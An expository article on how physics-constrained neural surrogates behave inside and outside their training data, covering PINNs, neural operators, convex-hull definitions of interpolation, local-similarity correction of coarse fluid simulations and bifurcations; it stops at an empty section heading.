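# Interpolation and extrapolation in physics-constrained neural models

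## Learned surrogates and the meaning of extrapolation

In computational physics, a surrogate is a trained model used in place of a numerical solver or an experiment. A solver predicts how a fluid moves or how heat spreads by solving the system's governing differential equation, usually on a fine grid and in small time steps. This is accurate but slow. One run may be practical, but an automated design search can need thousands, as Köhler (2026) points out in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*. *Operator Surrogates* (Schwab, Westermann and Zech, 2026) adds uncertainty estimates and digital twins (computer models that track a real machine or system) as tasks that require solving the same equation repeatedly with different inputs.

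Engineers used faster approximations before neural networks, such as dropping a dimension from the problem or stopping an iterative calculation early. Köhler notes that these shortcuts keep control over the numerical guarantees, which data-driven surrogates loosen. A neural surrogate is fast because it learns from examples, so its accuracy depends on which examples it was trained on. Many are accurate under conditions like those in the training data but badly wrong slightly outside them, even when their designers built the governing equation into the training. Much of the research on neural surrogates concerns whether they have learned the governing law or only the regime their data came from, meaning a range of conditions over which the system behaves in the same qualitative way.

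### A flow example

Take water flowing through a straight pipe. Its governing equation is the Navier–Stokes equation, which is Newton's second law for a fluid, together with the condition that the fluid keeps its volume. If one measures speeds in units of the average speed U and lengths in units of the pipe's diameter L, the pair reads

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + (1/Re) ∇²u,  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity and p the pressure. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the last term on the right is the friction between neighbouring layers. Only one number remains in the equation, the Reynolds number:

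Re = U L / ν

Here ν is the kinematic viscosity, the fluid's dynamic viscosity divided by its density. The Reynolds number, Re, measures the strength of inertial forces relative to viscous forces. Speed, diameter, viscosity and Re are all physical parameters, numbers that specify the case being solved.

Water has a ν of about 10⁻⁶ m²/s. At 0.1 m/s in a 1 cm pipe, Re is 1,000 and the flow is laminar, moving in smooth layers. At 1 m/s, Re is 10,000 and the flow is turbulent, full of eddies of many sizes. Turbulence usually begins at an Re of around 2,300. The same equation governs both flows, but its coefficient 1/Re is 0.001 for the laminar flow and 0.0001 for the turbulent one.

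### What goes in and what comes out

| Model | Input | Output | What a new case takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics-informed neural network (PINN) | a point in space and time | the solution at that point | new training, unless the physical parameter is also an input |
| Neural operator | a whole function, such as an initial state or a forcing | the solution function | one evaluation |
| Step-by-step emulator | the state now | the state one time step later | one evaluation per step |
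| Hybrid | the state now | the next state, from a solver with a learned part | a run of the solver |

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) introduced the PINN in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*. One example used Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional relative of Navier–Stokes, with the viscosity set to 0.01/π. The network had 3,021 adjustable weights and took a time t and a position x as inputs and returned the velocity u. It was trained on the correct velocity at 100 points, all at the starting time or on the boundary. In the interior, training penalised the amount by which the output violated the equation at 10,000 collocation points. The relative L2 error (the size of the error field divided by the size of the true field) was 0.00067, even though the solution develops a steep front.

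That network is trained only for a viscosity of 0.01/π. *Parameterized Temporal Extrapolation of PDEs via Disentangled Latent Dynamics Manifold Fusion* (Liang, Zhu and Gao, 2026) describes this as standard for PINNs, with each network fitting one configuration of parameters, boundary conditions and geometry. Asking how a model performs at a new viscosity makes sense only for later variants that take the physical parameters as extra inputs.

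A neural operator covers a family of cases from the start. The DeepONet design uses two networks. The branch network receives the input function λ, sampled at m fixed points, and returns p numbers b₁, …, bₚ. The trunk network receives a location x and also returns p numbers. In the notation of *Deep Learning Methods for Partial Differential Equations and Related Parameter Identification Problems* (2022), the prediction is

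u(x) ≈ Σₖ bₖ(λ) tₖ(x)

The trunk supplies p fixed shapes and the branch determines how much of each to mix in, so every prediction is a mixture of the same p shapes, however unusual the input.

*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that works on the field's frequencies instead. Each layer takes a Fourier transform, multiplies the lowest frequencies by trained weights, discards the rest and transforms back. It then adds a simple pointwise term and applies a nonlinear function. The network was trained only on solver data, without the governing equation. On a 256 × 256 grid, a prediction took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver. In the Navier–Stokes tests, the same design had an error below 1% at a viscosity of 10⁻³ but 8% at 10⁻⁴.

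Step-by-step emulators advance a simulation one time step at a time, as a solver does. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) describes the usual way to train them. One runs a solver from many initial states, splits the results into pairs of consecutive states, and trains the network to predict the later state in each pair from the earlier one. In use, the network takes each output as its next input, a process called a rollout. Training measures the error after one step, though the user may care about the error after a hundred.

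A hybrid model keeps a numerical solver and uses a neural network for part of the computation. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* (2026) cites learned models that run inside differentiable simulators, which can pass training signals back through the physics. According to Köhler, some older reduced-order models similarly approximated the rate of change in a compressed description of the system and used classical methods to step through time.

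### The training objective

Most of these models minimise some version of one objective:

L(θ) = L_data(θ) + λ L_phys(θ)

L_data = (1/N) Σᵢ |û(zᵢ) − uᵢ|²,  L_phys = (1/M) Σⱼ |R[û](zⱼ)|²

θ stands for the network's weights, û for its output, uᵢ for a known value at the point zᵢ, and zⱼ for the collocation points. The residual R is what remains after substituting û into the governing equation and moving every term to one side. For the Burgers example, it is û_t + û û_x − (0.01/π) û_xx, where subscripts denote derivatives. An exact solution makes the residual zero everywhere. The weight λ (unrelated to the DeepONet's input function) controls the tradeoff between reducing the data error and reducing the residual.

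Setting λ to zero leaves ordinary regression, which is how Li and colleagues trained their operator. Raissi and colleagues used λ = 1, with only initial and boundary values in the data term. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021) combines the two terms to train a neural operator across a family of cases, then fine-tunes it on the particular case the user wants.

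A physics loss of this kind is a soft penalty, so training can leave a small violation of the equation if that improves the fit to the data. Training also evaluates the equation only at the collocation points. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) stresses that such a penalty does not guarantee that the constraint holds everywhere, during training or afterwards.

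An exact constraint is built into the model itself. For a two-dimensional flow, the network can output a single function ψ, with the velocity defined as (∂ψ/∂y, −∂ψ/∂x). The divergence is then ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero. The predicted flow therefore conserves volume for all weights and inputs, including inputs far from the training data. *Physics-Constrained Machine Learning for Chemical Engineering* (2025) describes another method, which adds a projection layer that moves the raw output onto the set of outputs satisfying the constraint. Designers can usually make only part of the physics exact in this way, and a predicted velocity field can conserve volume and still be wrong.

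*Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning* (2026) uses the word "hard" for a training method that makes the equation hold exactly at chosen training samples. This is stricter than a penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the equation holds at any other input.

### Inside and outside the training data

The common definition of interpolation is geometric. Treat each training case as a point xᵢ, with one coordinate for each input variable. The convex hull of these points is the smallest convex set that contains them all; with two variables, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A new point z lies in the hull exactly when

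z = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every yᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ yᵢ = 1

Prediction is interpolation at points in the convex hull of the training inputs and extrapolation everywhere else. In *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) check whether a point is in the hull with a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. For a single variable such as viscosity, the hull is the interval from the lowest training value to the highest. With more variables, a point can be outside the hull even if each of its values is within the training range. For example, if the training runs include only low speed with low viscosity, high speed with low viscosity, and low speed with high viscosity, then high speed with high viscosity is outside the hull.

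*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this definition is not useful for the data neural networks normally work on. The argument starts from a theorem of Bárány and Füredi about N + 1 points drawn independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the last point lies in the convex hull of the first N tends to one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 10¹³ points.

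The same was true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues passed standard image collections through a pretrained network and kept a random selection of its 512 output dimensions. With ten dimensions, at least 90% of the test images fell in the hull of the training images. With thirty, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the two collections of photographs. Lying on a thin curve does not by itself make data more likely to fall in the hull, because the likelihood depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. Since image classifiers work well regardless, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that hull membership is a poor indicator of accuracy.

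Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had looked in the wrong space. He compressed the 128-dimensional last hidden layer of several image classifiers and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data. Closeness to training examples was a better guide to accuracy than hull membership, which fits a warning from Barbiero and colleagues that a point just outside the hull can be easier to predict than one in a sparse region inside it. All of this evidence comes from classification, so the geometry carries over to physical surrogates but the accuracy figures do not.

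For a surrogate, the objection applies only to some inputs. Viscosity is a single number, so two training runs at the ends of a range put every value between them in the convex hull of the training data. An initial velocity field on a 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 values per component, and a new field will hardly ever lie in the convex hull of a thousand training fields. The same prediction can therefore be interpolation in viscosity and extrapolation in the initial state.

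Even when a few numbers describe each case, whether a new case counts as interpolation depends on which numbers are used. In the pipe example, the training data might consist of two water flows, one at 0.1 m/s in a 1 cm pipe and one at 0.01 m/s in a 10 cm pipe. Both are laminar, with a Reynolds number of 1,000. The case halfway between them, 0.055 m/s in a 5.5 cm pipe, is interpolation in speed and diameter, but its Reynolds number is 3,025, about three times that of either training flow and past the usual onset of turbulence.

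It works the other way too. A fluid ten times as viscous as water, moving at 1 m/s through the 1 cm pipe, is far outside the training data in both speed and viscosity, but its Reynolds number is 1,000 and in scaled units its flow is identical to a training case. "Extrapolation" means nothing until someone names the variables. (Re itself describes the whole pipe, and coverage of the local conditions in a small part of the flow is a separate matter.)

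### Parameters, time and input functions

Tests of surrogates mostly vary physical parameters, time, or input functions. Liang and colleagues use the convex hull of the training parameters to separate parameter interpolation from extrapolation, and they split time into a training interval and a later one. This gives four kinds of test: parameter interpolation, parameter extrapolation, temporal extrapolation, and a joint test at new parameters and later times. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) also considers combinations of physical effects that appeared only one at a time in the training data. Both coefficients are then within their training ranges, but their combination lies outside the hull.

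A PINN takes t as an input, so a later time is a coordinate beyond the training range. The emulators of Koehler and Thuerey do not take time as an input. They reach later times by taking more steps, and whether a step resembles the training data depends on the state it starts from. Koehler and Thuerey therefore separate temporal generalisation (more steps than in training) from state-space generalisation, which covers new initial conditions and rollouts long enough for the physics to enter a regime poorly represented in the training data. A long rollout can therefore become extrapolation along the input axis.

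Input functions are the initial, boundary and forcing fields, and they raise the high-dimension problem again. In *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, Rowan (2026) writes a forcing as a weighted sum of fixed shapes, draws the coefficients from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and takes a ball of radius 3σ as the training region. With two coefficients, that ball holds about 99% of the training inputs. With twenty, it would hold under 2%, because the typical distance from the centre grows with the square root of the number of coefficients. The radius therefore has to grow with the number of coefficients. Rowan's more general rule allows this by defining the training region as the smallest convex region that holds a chosen high percentage of the inputs.

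A model can stay accurate even when test inputs lie far along this axis. Standard theory bounds the error on new inputs by the error on familiar ones plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, note that stretching a d-dimensional cube of inputs by δ on each side gives a penalty of about δ√d, so the bound soon becomes useless. They prove a much better bound for holomorphic operators (those smooth enough for a power series to represent them locally) whose later input coordinates matter less and less. For suitable networks, the error over a larger domain of known size then falls as a power of the number of training samples, wherever in that domain the test inputs lie. In their Navier–Stokes experiment, a Fourier neural operator's error on shifted inputs fell as the training set grew, though more slowly than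 its error on familiar inputs. The theorem does not cover solutions that change abruptly when a flow turns turbulent, because they lack the smoothness it requires.

### Two senses of generalisation

In most of machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on new samples from the distribution that produced its training data. The usual test is to hold back a random part of the data. Rowan argues that scientists want more. An engineer who looks up the stiffness of steel does not ask how far the laboratory stretched its test piece, because the equations of elasticity apply wherever their assumptions hold. For Rowan, a model generalises if its error stays below a chosen threshold over a chosen region outside the training data. The region must be finite, because even a tiny error in a coefficient can produce an enormous error under a large enough forcing.

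A surrogate can pass the ordinary test and fail the strict one. If all the pipe data lie between Re = 500 and Re = 1,500, a random split keeps every test case in that range, so an excellent score is not evidence of accuracy at Re = 3,025. Rowan claims that a model can meet the strict standard only if its mathematical form matches that of the governing equation and the data fix its parameters uniquely. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Adcock and colleagues, who proved that fairly generic networks can reach any threshold on a bounded region, given enough clean data and a smooth enough operator.

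## Global conditions and local physics

Engineers usually describe the conditions a model must handle in global terms, such as the shape and size of the equipment, its wall temperatures and the overall Reynolds number. But the fluid in any small region responds mostly to its immediate surroundings. A case with new global conditions can therefore be made up of local conditions that appear in the training data. Local conditions missing from the training data can also occur in a case whose global conditions are in the middle of the training range.

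Nuclear engineers cannot run accident tests on a full-size reactor, so they test small rigs and use computer models to extrapolate the results to the plant. They cannot simulate the whole plant in full detail either. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Computationally Efficient CFD Prediction of Bubbly Flow using Physics-Guided Deep Learning*, cite a simulation of a single coolant channel that used 1.1 billion cells and took about 730,000 core-hours. Its Reynolds number was 80,000, compared with about 500,000 in a working reactor.

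### Four kinds of coverage

In *Using Deep Learning to Explore Local Physical Similarity for Global-scale Bridging*, Bao, Dinh and colleagues (2020) ask whether a new case's global conditions lie within the range of the existing cases, and whether its local physics does. They illustrate the four possible combinations with pipe flow at five Reynolds numbers. The flow is laminar at 100, in transition at 2,500, and turbulent at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

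| Existing cases (Re) | New case (Re) | Global condition | Local physics | Do the data help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 and 30,000 | 20,000 | interpolation | interpolation | yes |
| 100 and 10,000 | 2,500 | interpolation | extrapolation | no |
| 10,000 and 20,000 | 30,000 | extrapolation | interpolation | possibly |
| 100 and 2,500 | 10,000 | extrapolation | extrapolation | no |

Textbook formulas for pipe friction show how much the regime matters. The friction factor, a dimensionless measure of the pressure lost along the pipe, is 64/Re in laminar flow and about 0.316/Re^(1/4) in turbulent flow through a smooth pipe, where Re is the Reynolds number. It is 0.64 at Re = 100 and 0.032 at Re = 10,000. Interpolating between those two points with a straight line on logarithmic axes gives 0.078 at Re = 2,500, far above both the laminar formula's 0.026 and the turbulent formula's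 0.045. Extrapolating the same way from Re = 10,000 and 20,000 to 30,000 matches the turbulent formula, because that formula is a straight line on those axes.

Bao and colleagues conclude that existing data are useless in any quantity when the local physics is new. This is a fair description of a model that learns only from examples, but it is too strong for a model that contains the governing equation, since Navier–Stokes covers all five flows. Such gaps in the data are common wherever a system has a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in a parameter switches it to a different kind of solution.

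They hope to predict 30,000 from 10,000 and 20,000, which they call "global extrapolation through local interpolation". A weather model has a similar task if it must predict a strong cyclone in an ocean basin where it was trained only on weak ones, but was trained on strong cyclones from other basins.

In the pipe example, "local physics" means little more than the name of the regime. Whether the flow at a Reynolds number (Re) of 30,000 is locally new depends on what one measures. In units of the average speed divided by the diameter, the velocity gradient at the wall is Re/8 times the friction factor, or about 40, 66 and 90 for the three turbulent flows, so the flow at 30,000 is locally new. Turbulence researchers instead measure speed and distance near the wall in units based on the wall friction. In those units, the velocity profiles close to the wall are nearly identical, so the same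 flow is locally familiar.

### Learning the error of a coarse simulation

Bao and colleagues turned this idea into a method called feature similarity measurement. It starts from a coarse-grid simulation, which takes little computing time, in a program such as GOTHIC, which engineers use to analyse reactor containment buildings. These programs replace the thin layers near walls with empirical formulas that use the cell size as a length parameter, so smaller cells do not reliably give better answers. In an earlier study, *A Data-driven Framework for Error Estimation and Mesh-Model Optimization* (2018), Bao, Dinh and colleagues estimated the error in the temperature of air leaving a heated cavity. The error was 1.88 degrees with 10 cells per side, 0.96 with 15, 1.74 with 25 and 0.89 with 30.

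For each training case, one runs both the coarse simulation and an expensive fine one, averages the fine result over each coarse cell, and subtracts. A neural network then learns to predict that difference from features of the coarse simulation. For a new case one runs only the coarse simulation and corrects it:

q_corrected = q_coarse + f(features)

Here q is a velocity or a temperature in one cell and f is the network. In the cavity studies the network had 30 inputs. Twenty-five were first and second derivatives of velocity, temperature, pressure and turbulent energy, estimated from neighbouring cells. The other five were local dimensionless numbers:

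- a Reynolds number for the cell
- the Grashof number, which compares buoyancy with viscosity
- the Richardson number, Gr/Re², which compares buoyancy with the imposed flow
- the Prandtl number, which compares how fast momentum and heat spread
- the ratio of turbulent to molecular viscosity

The cell's position is not an input, so a cell near the ceiling of one cavity can match a cell somewhere else in another.

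This is easier than predicting the whole flow because the solver still handles the conservation equations and boundary conditions, and the network only has to correct the solver's errors. But the coarse simulation has to be roughly right to begin with. *Improving CFD simulations by local machine-learned correction* (2023) describes a similar cell-by-cell correction of velocity and also warns that the network has to extrapolate if the grid is too coarse to resolve an important detail.

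### Measuring the distance to the training data

To judge how well the training data cover a new case, Bao and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate the density of training points around a new point q:

p(q) = 1/(n h₁h₂…h_d) · Σᵢ Πⱼ k((qⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/hⱼ)

There are n training points and d features, and xᵢⱼ is feature j of training point i. The kernel k is a smooth bump and hⱼ sets its width, so each training point adds a small hill of density around itself. They convert the density to a distance,

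D(q) = 1 − p/(p + 0.1)

which is near 0 where training points are dense and near 1 where there are none. The figure they report for a test is the average of D over all the cells in it.

An older alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean of the training data, allowing for their spread and correlations. It suits data that form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. If the data form two clouds, say one laminar and one turbulent, a transitional point halfway between them is close to the mean and gets a distance near zero, even if there are no data nearby. The kernel density would correctly be low there. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2016) compared the two measures on learned turbulence models in *A Priori Assessment of Prediction Confidence for Data-Driven Turbulence Modeling*. Prediction error rose with both distances but correlated more closely with the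 kernel-density version. *Review of Physics-based and Data-driven Multiscale Simulation Methods for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2021) calls it "almost meaningless" to use a learned model outside its training domain, but also says that it isn't easy to tell where that domain ends.

### Tests in a heated cavity

The main tests used a two-dimensional cavity with a cold top wall. Hot air enters low on one side wall and leaves through a vent on the other. The basic data set has twelve cases in a cavity one metre square, with air entering at 30 to 63 °C and 0.1 to 0.4 m/s.

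The 2018 study used these cases to extrapolate towards stronger buoyancy. The network was trained on the seven coolest cases, up to 48 °C, and then corrected simulations at 51, 54, 57 and 60 °C. The mean squared errors in temperature were 0.20, 2.01, 2.11 and 2.69, and the distances were 0.228, 0.249, 0.283 and 0.345. The uncorrected error at 60 °C was 24.3, so the method clearly worked. The distance ranked the four cases correctly by error but was a poor guide to the size of the error. Between 51 and 54 °C, the distance rose by only 0.021 while the error rose tenfold. Between 54 and 60 °C, the distance rose by 0.096 but the error rose by only about a third.

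The 2020 study changed the cavity itself. The table gives root-mean-square errors divided by the mean of the true values. Air circulates in both directions, so the mean of a velocity component can be small, which inflates the velocity errors.

| What changed | Training cases | Error in horizontal velocity | Error in temperature | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square to rectangular | 12 | 0.271 | 0.022 | 0.319 |
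| Square to rectangular | 7 | 0.264 | 0.024 | 0.289 |
| Square to rectangular | 3 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.277 |
| Rectangular to square | 6 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.269 |
| Top wall loses 100 W/m² | 12 | 0.254 | 0.034 | 0.247 |
| Top wall loses 120 W/m² | 12 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.244 |
| Top wall loses 150 W/m² | 12 | 0.280 | 0.043 | 0.249 |
| Top wall loses 200 W/m² | 12 | 0.623 | 0.087 | 0.257 |
| Side of 1.2 m | 12 | 0.291 | 0.043 | 0.254 or 0.204 |
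| Side of 1.5 m | 12 | 0.552 | 0.083 | 0.282 |
| Side of 2 m | 12 | 0.803 | 0.123 | 0.306 |

(Bao and colleagues print two different distances for the 1.2 m cavity.)

The rectangular cavities were a fifth lower or a fifth narrower than the square ones. Cutting the training set from seven square cavities to three reduced the velocity error from 0.264 to 0.028. Bao and colleagues infer that the training data's similarity to the target case matters more than its quantity, and that dissimilar data can make the network's predictions worse.

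This experiment doesn't isolate local similarity. In the three cases that were kept, air entered at 45, 48 and 51 °C and at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 m/s, and the rectangular test cases cover the same temperatures and speeds. Injection is a global condition, and going from seven cases to three removed every case with different injection temperatures. The remaining cases therefore matched the test cases in everything but shape.

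The distances do not account for the result either. Going from twelve cases to seven lowered the distance by 0.030 but barely changed the velocity error and slightly raised the temperature error. Going from seven to three lowered the distance by only 0.012 but cut the velocity error by a factor of more than nine.

All three training sets also contain the same three matching cases, so the larger sets cover everything the smallest one does. Their distances are higher because the density formula divides by the number of training points, so faraway cases reduce the weight of nearby ones. More likely, a network of a given size fitted three similar cases closely and twelve varied ones less well, which would be an effect of training rather than coverage. Training on three square cavities with different injection conditions but an equally small distance would test this.

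In the four boundary-condition tests, the top wall removed heat at a fixed, uniform rate, whereas in training it had a fixed temperature of 20 °C. The rates were within the training cases' range of average heat loss, 27 to 285 W/m², so by that measure the tests were interpolations. The air entered at 48 °C and 0.3 m/s, as in one of the training cases. The distances were lower than in any geometry test, but the velocity errors were 6 to 22 times the error in the three-case geometry test. The distance therefore can't be used to rank one kind of change against another, although it ranked these four tests correctly among themselves.

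The worst temperature errors were in the top left of the cavity. When the top wall has a fixed temperature, its left end loses much less heat than its right end. With a uniform heat loss, the left end must lose as much as the rest, which the coarse program's heat-transfer formulas can't reproduce. At 120 W/m², the temperatures of the two top corners differed by 30 °C in the fine simulation but only 10 °C in the coarse one. In the training case with the same injection, the differences were 18 °C and 8 °C, so the network was trained on a much smaller discrepancy.

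Bao and colleagues classify that corner as local extrapolation and the rest of the cavity as local interpolation. They found the problem by comparing with the fine simulation, which someone using the method on a new case would not have. One bad corner barely changes an average over the whole cavity, so a cell-by-cell map of the distance would be a better warning.

The size tests had the worst results. In the 2 m cavity, the correction slightly increased the temperature error, from 0.118 to 0.123, and reduced the horizontal velocity error only from 1.04 to 0.80. The test cells were 1/25, 1/20 and 1/15 m wide, within the training range of 1/30 to 1/10 m, although Bao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to test cells being much smaller than the training cells.

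Buoyancy is a more plausible cause. The global Grashof number grows with the cube of the height, so doubling the cavity's height multiplies it by eight. For air entering at 48 °C, that gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁰, nearly six times the highest value in the training data.

Dividing each gradient by a typical value for its cavity improved the results without adding any data. Velocity gradients, for example, were divided by the ratio of the injection speed to the cavity's width. In the 2 m cavity, this lowered the velocity error from 0.80 to 0.60, the temperature error from 0.123 to 0.065 and the distance from 0.306 to 0.251. The flow was the same in both tests, so it had been "locally new" partly because of the choice of inputs.

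### Bubbly flow

The bubbly-flow study by Bao and colleagues applied the method to water and gas bubbles rising through a pipe. It covered 42 experimental conditions, combining six liquid flow rates with seven gas flow rates. The coarse simulation had 10 cells between the wall and the centre of the pipe, and the fine one had 25. Near the wall, the coarse simulation produced peaks in velocity and gas content that the fine one did not.

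The network took 27 local features as input and removed most of these peaks. In the main test, Case 35, the error in gas velocity fell from 0.050 to 0.006 and the error in gas content from 0.193 to 0.016. Training and simulation together took about 6.6% of the fine simulation's computing time.

Bao and colleagues describe Case 35 as an extrapolation in the gas flow rate, although by the convex-hull definition it is interpolation in both flow rates. Its gas flow rate of 0.347 m/s is the highest in the data, but five other cases share it. Case 35 lies on the straight line between two of these, one with a lower liquid flow rate and one with a higher liquid flow rate. In a harder test, they trained the network on 35 cases and applied it to six with a liquid flow rate 28% above the training maximum. They report the results only as a plot, in which the error falls as similarity rises.

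The study's most useful idea is a way to choose training data. For each cell in Case 35, the researchers picked the 100 most similar cells from all the other cases. The chosen cells came from 33 to 36 of the 41 available cases, depending on the quantity, and some of those cases had quite different flow rates. For gas velocity, the similarity score was 0.45, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for training sets chosen by global conditions. These results are some evidence that local conditions recur across very different cases. The higher score doesn't show that predictions improve, because the method selects cells for their similarity.

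In that study, the fine simulation used the same formulas for the forces between bubbles and water as the coarse one, so the network mainly learned to correct errors due to the grid. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Interfacial Momentum Closures in Coarse-Mesh CFD Two-Phase Flow Simulation*, added experimental data because no single set of such formulas is accurate over the whole range of conditions. They say the method needs enough data, a flexible enough network and high enough similarity, but they leave it to later work to determine how much of each is enough.

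### Falling back on the original model

A standard neural network returns a correction for any input, even one very unlike its training data. Srivastava and Duraisamy (2021), in *Generalizable Physics-constrained Modeling using Learning and Inference assisted by Feature-space Engineering*, tried to avoid this with "localised learning", which changes a model only near the available data.

They worked on bypass transition, in which disturbances in the surrounding stream make the thin layer of fluid along a surface turbulent. Their model tracks the intermittency, the fraction of time for which the flow at a point is turbulent. Before any learning, the model drives this to 1, so it predicts turbulence all along the surface. Srivastava and Duraisamy replaced that 1 with a learned value β, which can be low where the flow should stay laminar. It depends on three local features with fixed ranges:

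- η₁, a local Reynolds number divided by an estimate of the value at which transition starts, capped at 3
- η₂ = d/(d + √k/ω), which compares the distance d to the wall with √k/ω, the typical size of the turbulent eddies
- η₃ = ν/(ν + ν_t), which compares the fluid's own viscosity ν with the extra viscosity ν_t due to turbulence

They divided the space of possible feature values into 30 × 10 × 10 boxes and set β to 1 in all of them. Training then adjusted β only near feature values that occur in the training flows.

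The training data were friction measurements along only two flat plates. On one the pressure was constant, and on the other transition happened where the pressure was falling along the flow. The model predicted the location of transition reasonably well on three of four new plates. On the remaining one, transition happened where the pressure rose strongly. The features there were outside the learned region, β stayed at 1, and the model predicted transition too early.

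Srivastava and Duraisamy also tested the model on four turbine-blade cases, whose geometry is very different from that of the training flows. The model did well on two of them and on one side of the blade in a third. In the fourth, it predicted transition too early on both sides, which they traced to a range of η₁ and η₂ that the training flows barely covered. The model was trained on only two flat plates, so its successes on turbine blades are better evidence than the cavity tests are that local physics can carry over to a new geometry.

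The failures were also predictable in kind, since a model without data reverts to predicting early turbulence. Srivastava and Duraisamy go further, saying the corrected model will always be at least as good as the original. That doesn't follow because, as they note themselves, a correction in one place changes the flow, and therefore the features, elsewhere.

For comparison, Srivastava and Duraisamy replaced the boxes with three ordinary neural networks. All three failed on the training plates, predicting partly laminar flow along the whole length. This shows how hard such networks are to train inside a flow solver, though they accept that better training methods might work. The comparison gives little evidence about how a successfully trained network would extrapolate.

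With boxes a third as wide or less along each feature, the results on the plates were similar, but nearly all the turbine predictions put transition too early. Each measurement influenced a smaller region, so more of the turbine flow fell in boxes where β was still 1.

### Choosing the features

Both methods use a chosen list of features to determine whether a flow is familiar. If the list leaves out something important, two cells can have identical features but need different corrections. In an example from Srivastava and Duraisamy, the viscosity ratio η₃ is close to 1 both in a laminar layer, where β should be low, and in the very thin sublayer next to the wall under a turbulent flow, where β should be 1. With η₃ alone, training would produce a compromise that is wrong in both places, and a density distance computed from η₃ would still indicate excellent coverage. Adding η₂ distinguishes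 the two regions.

Each added feature adds a dimension, and data become sparse quickly as dimensions increase. Srivastava and Duraisamy divided a space of three features into 3,000 boxes. Dividing each of the 30 features in the cavity studies into ten intervals would produce 10³⁰ boxes.

The features that worked best also used some nonlocal quantities. The rescaled gradients in the size tests include the injection speed and the width of the cavity, and η₁ uses the speed of the stream outside the layer. In one of the turbine cases, the predicted transition moved considerably when Srivastava and Duraisamy changed how far from the blade they measured that outer stream.

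Srivastava and Duraisamy chose their features by expert judgement. In the 2018 study, Bao and colleagues started with 30 features and ranked them with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Dropping the five lowest-ranked features left the errors almost unchanged and more than halved the training time. Keeping only the top 16 made the error in horizontal velocity six times as large.

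A ranking like this depends on the regime the data came from. Four of the five discarded features were pressure derivatives, which ranked low because the pressure hardly varies inside the cavity. In a flow driven by pressure differences, they could be among the most important inputs, and a model without them could not account for the change in regime.

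## Why behaviour changes between neighbouring parameter ranges

A small change in a physical parameter can change a system's long-run behaviour, even though the governing equation keeps the same form. The equation determines whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks, and the growth rate usually varies smoothly with the parameter. But the outcome depends on the sign of that rate, so a disturbance that dies out at a rate of −0.01 eventually dominates at +0.01.

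In dynamical systems theory, a system's state space is the set of all states it can be in. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in. It can be a single resting state, a repeating cycle, or a chaotic attractor, on which the motion never repeats and tiny differences grow quickly. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it. A system is multistable if it has two or more attractors at the same parameter values, so the starting state determines which one the system reaches. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in the attractors as a parameter varies.

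### An illustration with one variable

As an illustration, take the equation

dx/dt = μx − x³

where μ is the physical parameter. The state x = 0 is always an equilibrium, because both terms vanish there. Close to zero, x³ is tiny and x grows or shrinks at the rate μ. If μ is negative, x decays to zero. If μ is positive, x grows until the two terms balance, at √μ or −√μ. The bifurcation is at μ = 0, where one attractor gives way to two. At μ = 0.25 the attractors are 0.5 and −0.5, and their basins are the positive and the negative starting values.

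Suppose the training data have μ between −1 and −0.2 and starting values within 0.1 of zero. Every trajectory decays to zero. The ratio of the cubic term to the linear one is x²/|μ|, which is at most 0.01/0.2, or 5%. The table compares three models that fit these data well. Its last column is for trajectories that start from x = 0.1.

| Model | Equation | Largest error in x on the training range | Prediction for μ = 0.25 at t = 20 |
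| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Returns to zero" | dx/dt = −\|μ\|x | just under 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Linear term only | dx/dt = μx | just under 0.001 | 14.8 |
| Right form, precise data | dx/dt = μx − x³ | 0 | 0.50 (correct) |

The "returns to zero" model and the linear model are the same equation whenever μ is negative, so they fit any data from the training range equally well. At μ = 0.25, the linear model correctly predicts that zero is unstable and gets the initial growth rate nearly right, but its prediction then grows without limit.

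A model with the right form still needs precise data. If the fitted cubic coefficient is 1.1 instead of 1, the predicted resting state is 0.48, a small error. If noise makes the coefficient slightly negative, the prediction grows without bound. The cubic term changes the training trajectories by less than 0.001, so with measurement errors of 0.01 it would take a great many measurements even to get its sign right. Training with starting values of up to 1 would solve the problem without new values of μ, since the cubic term there is up to five times the linear one.

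Distance from the training range doesn't cause the failures. For the same starting values, all three models are accurate at μ = −2, which is more than twice as far from that range as μ = 0.25.

### Unseen basins

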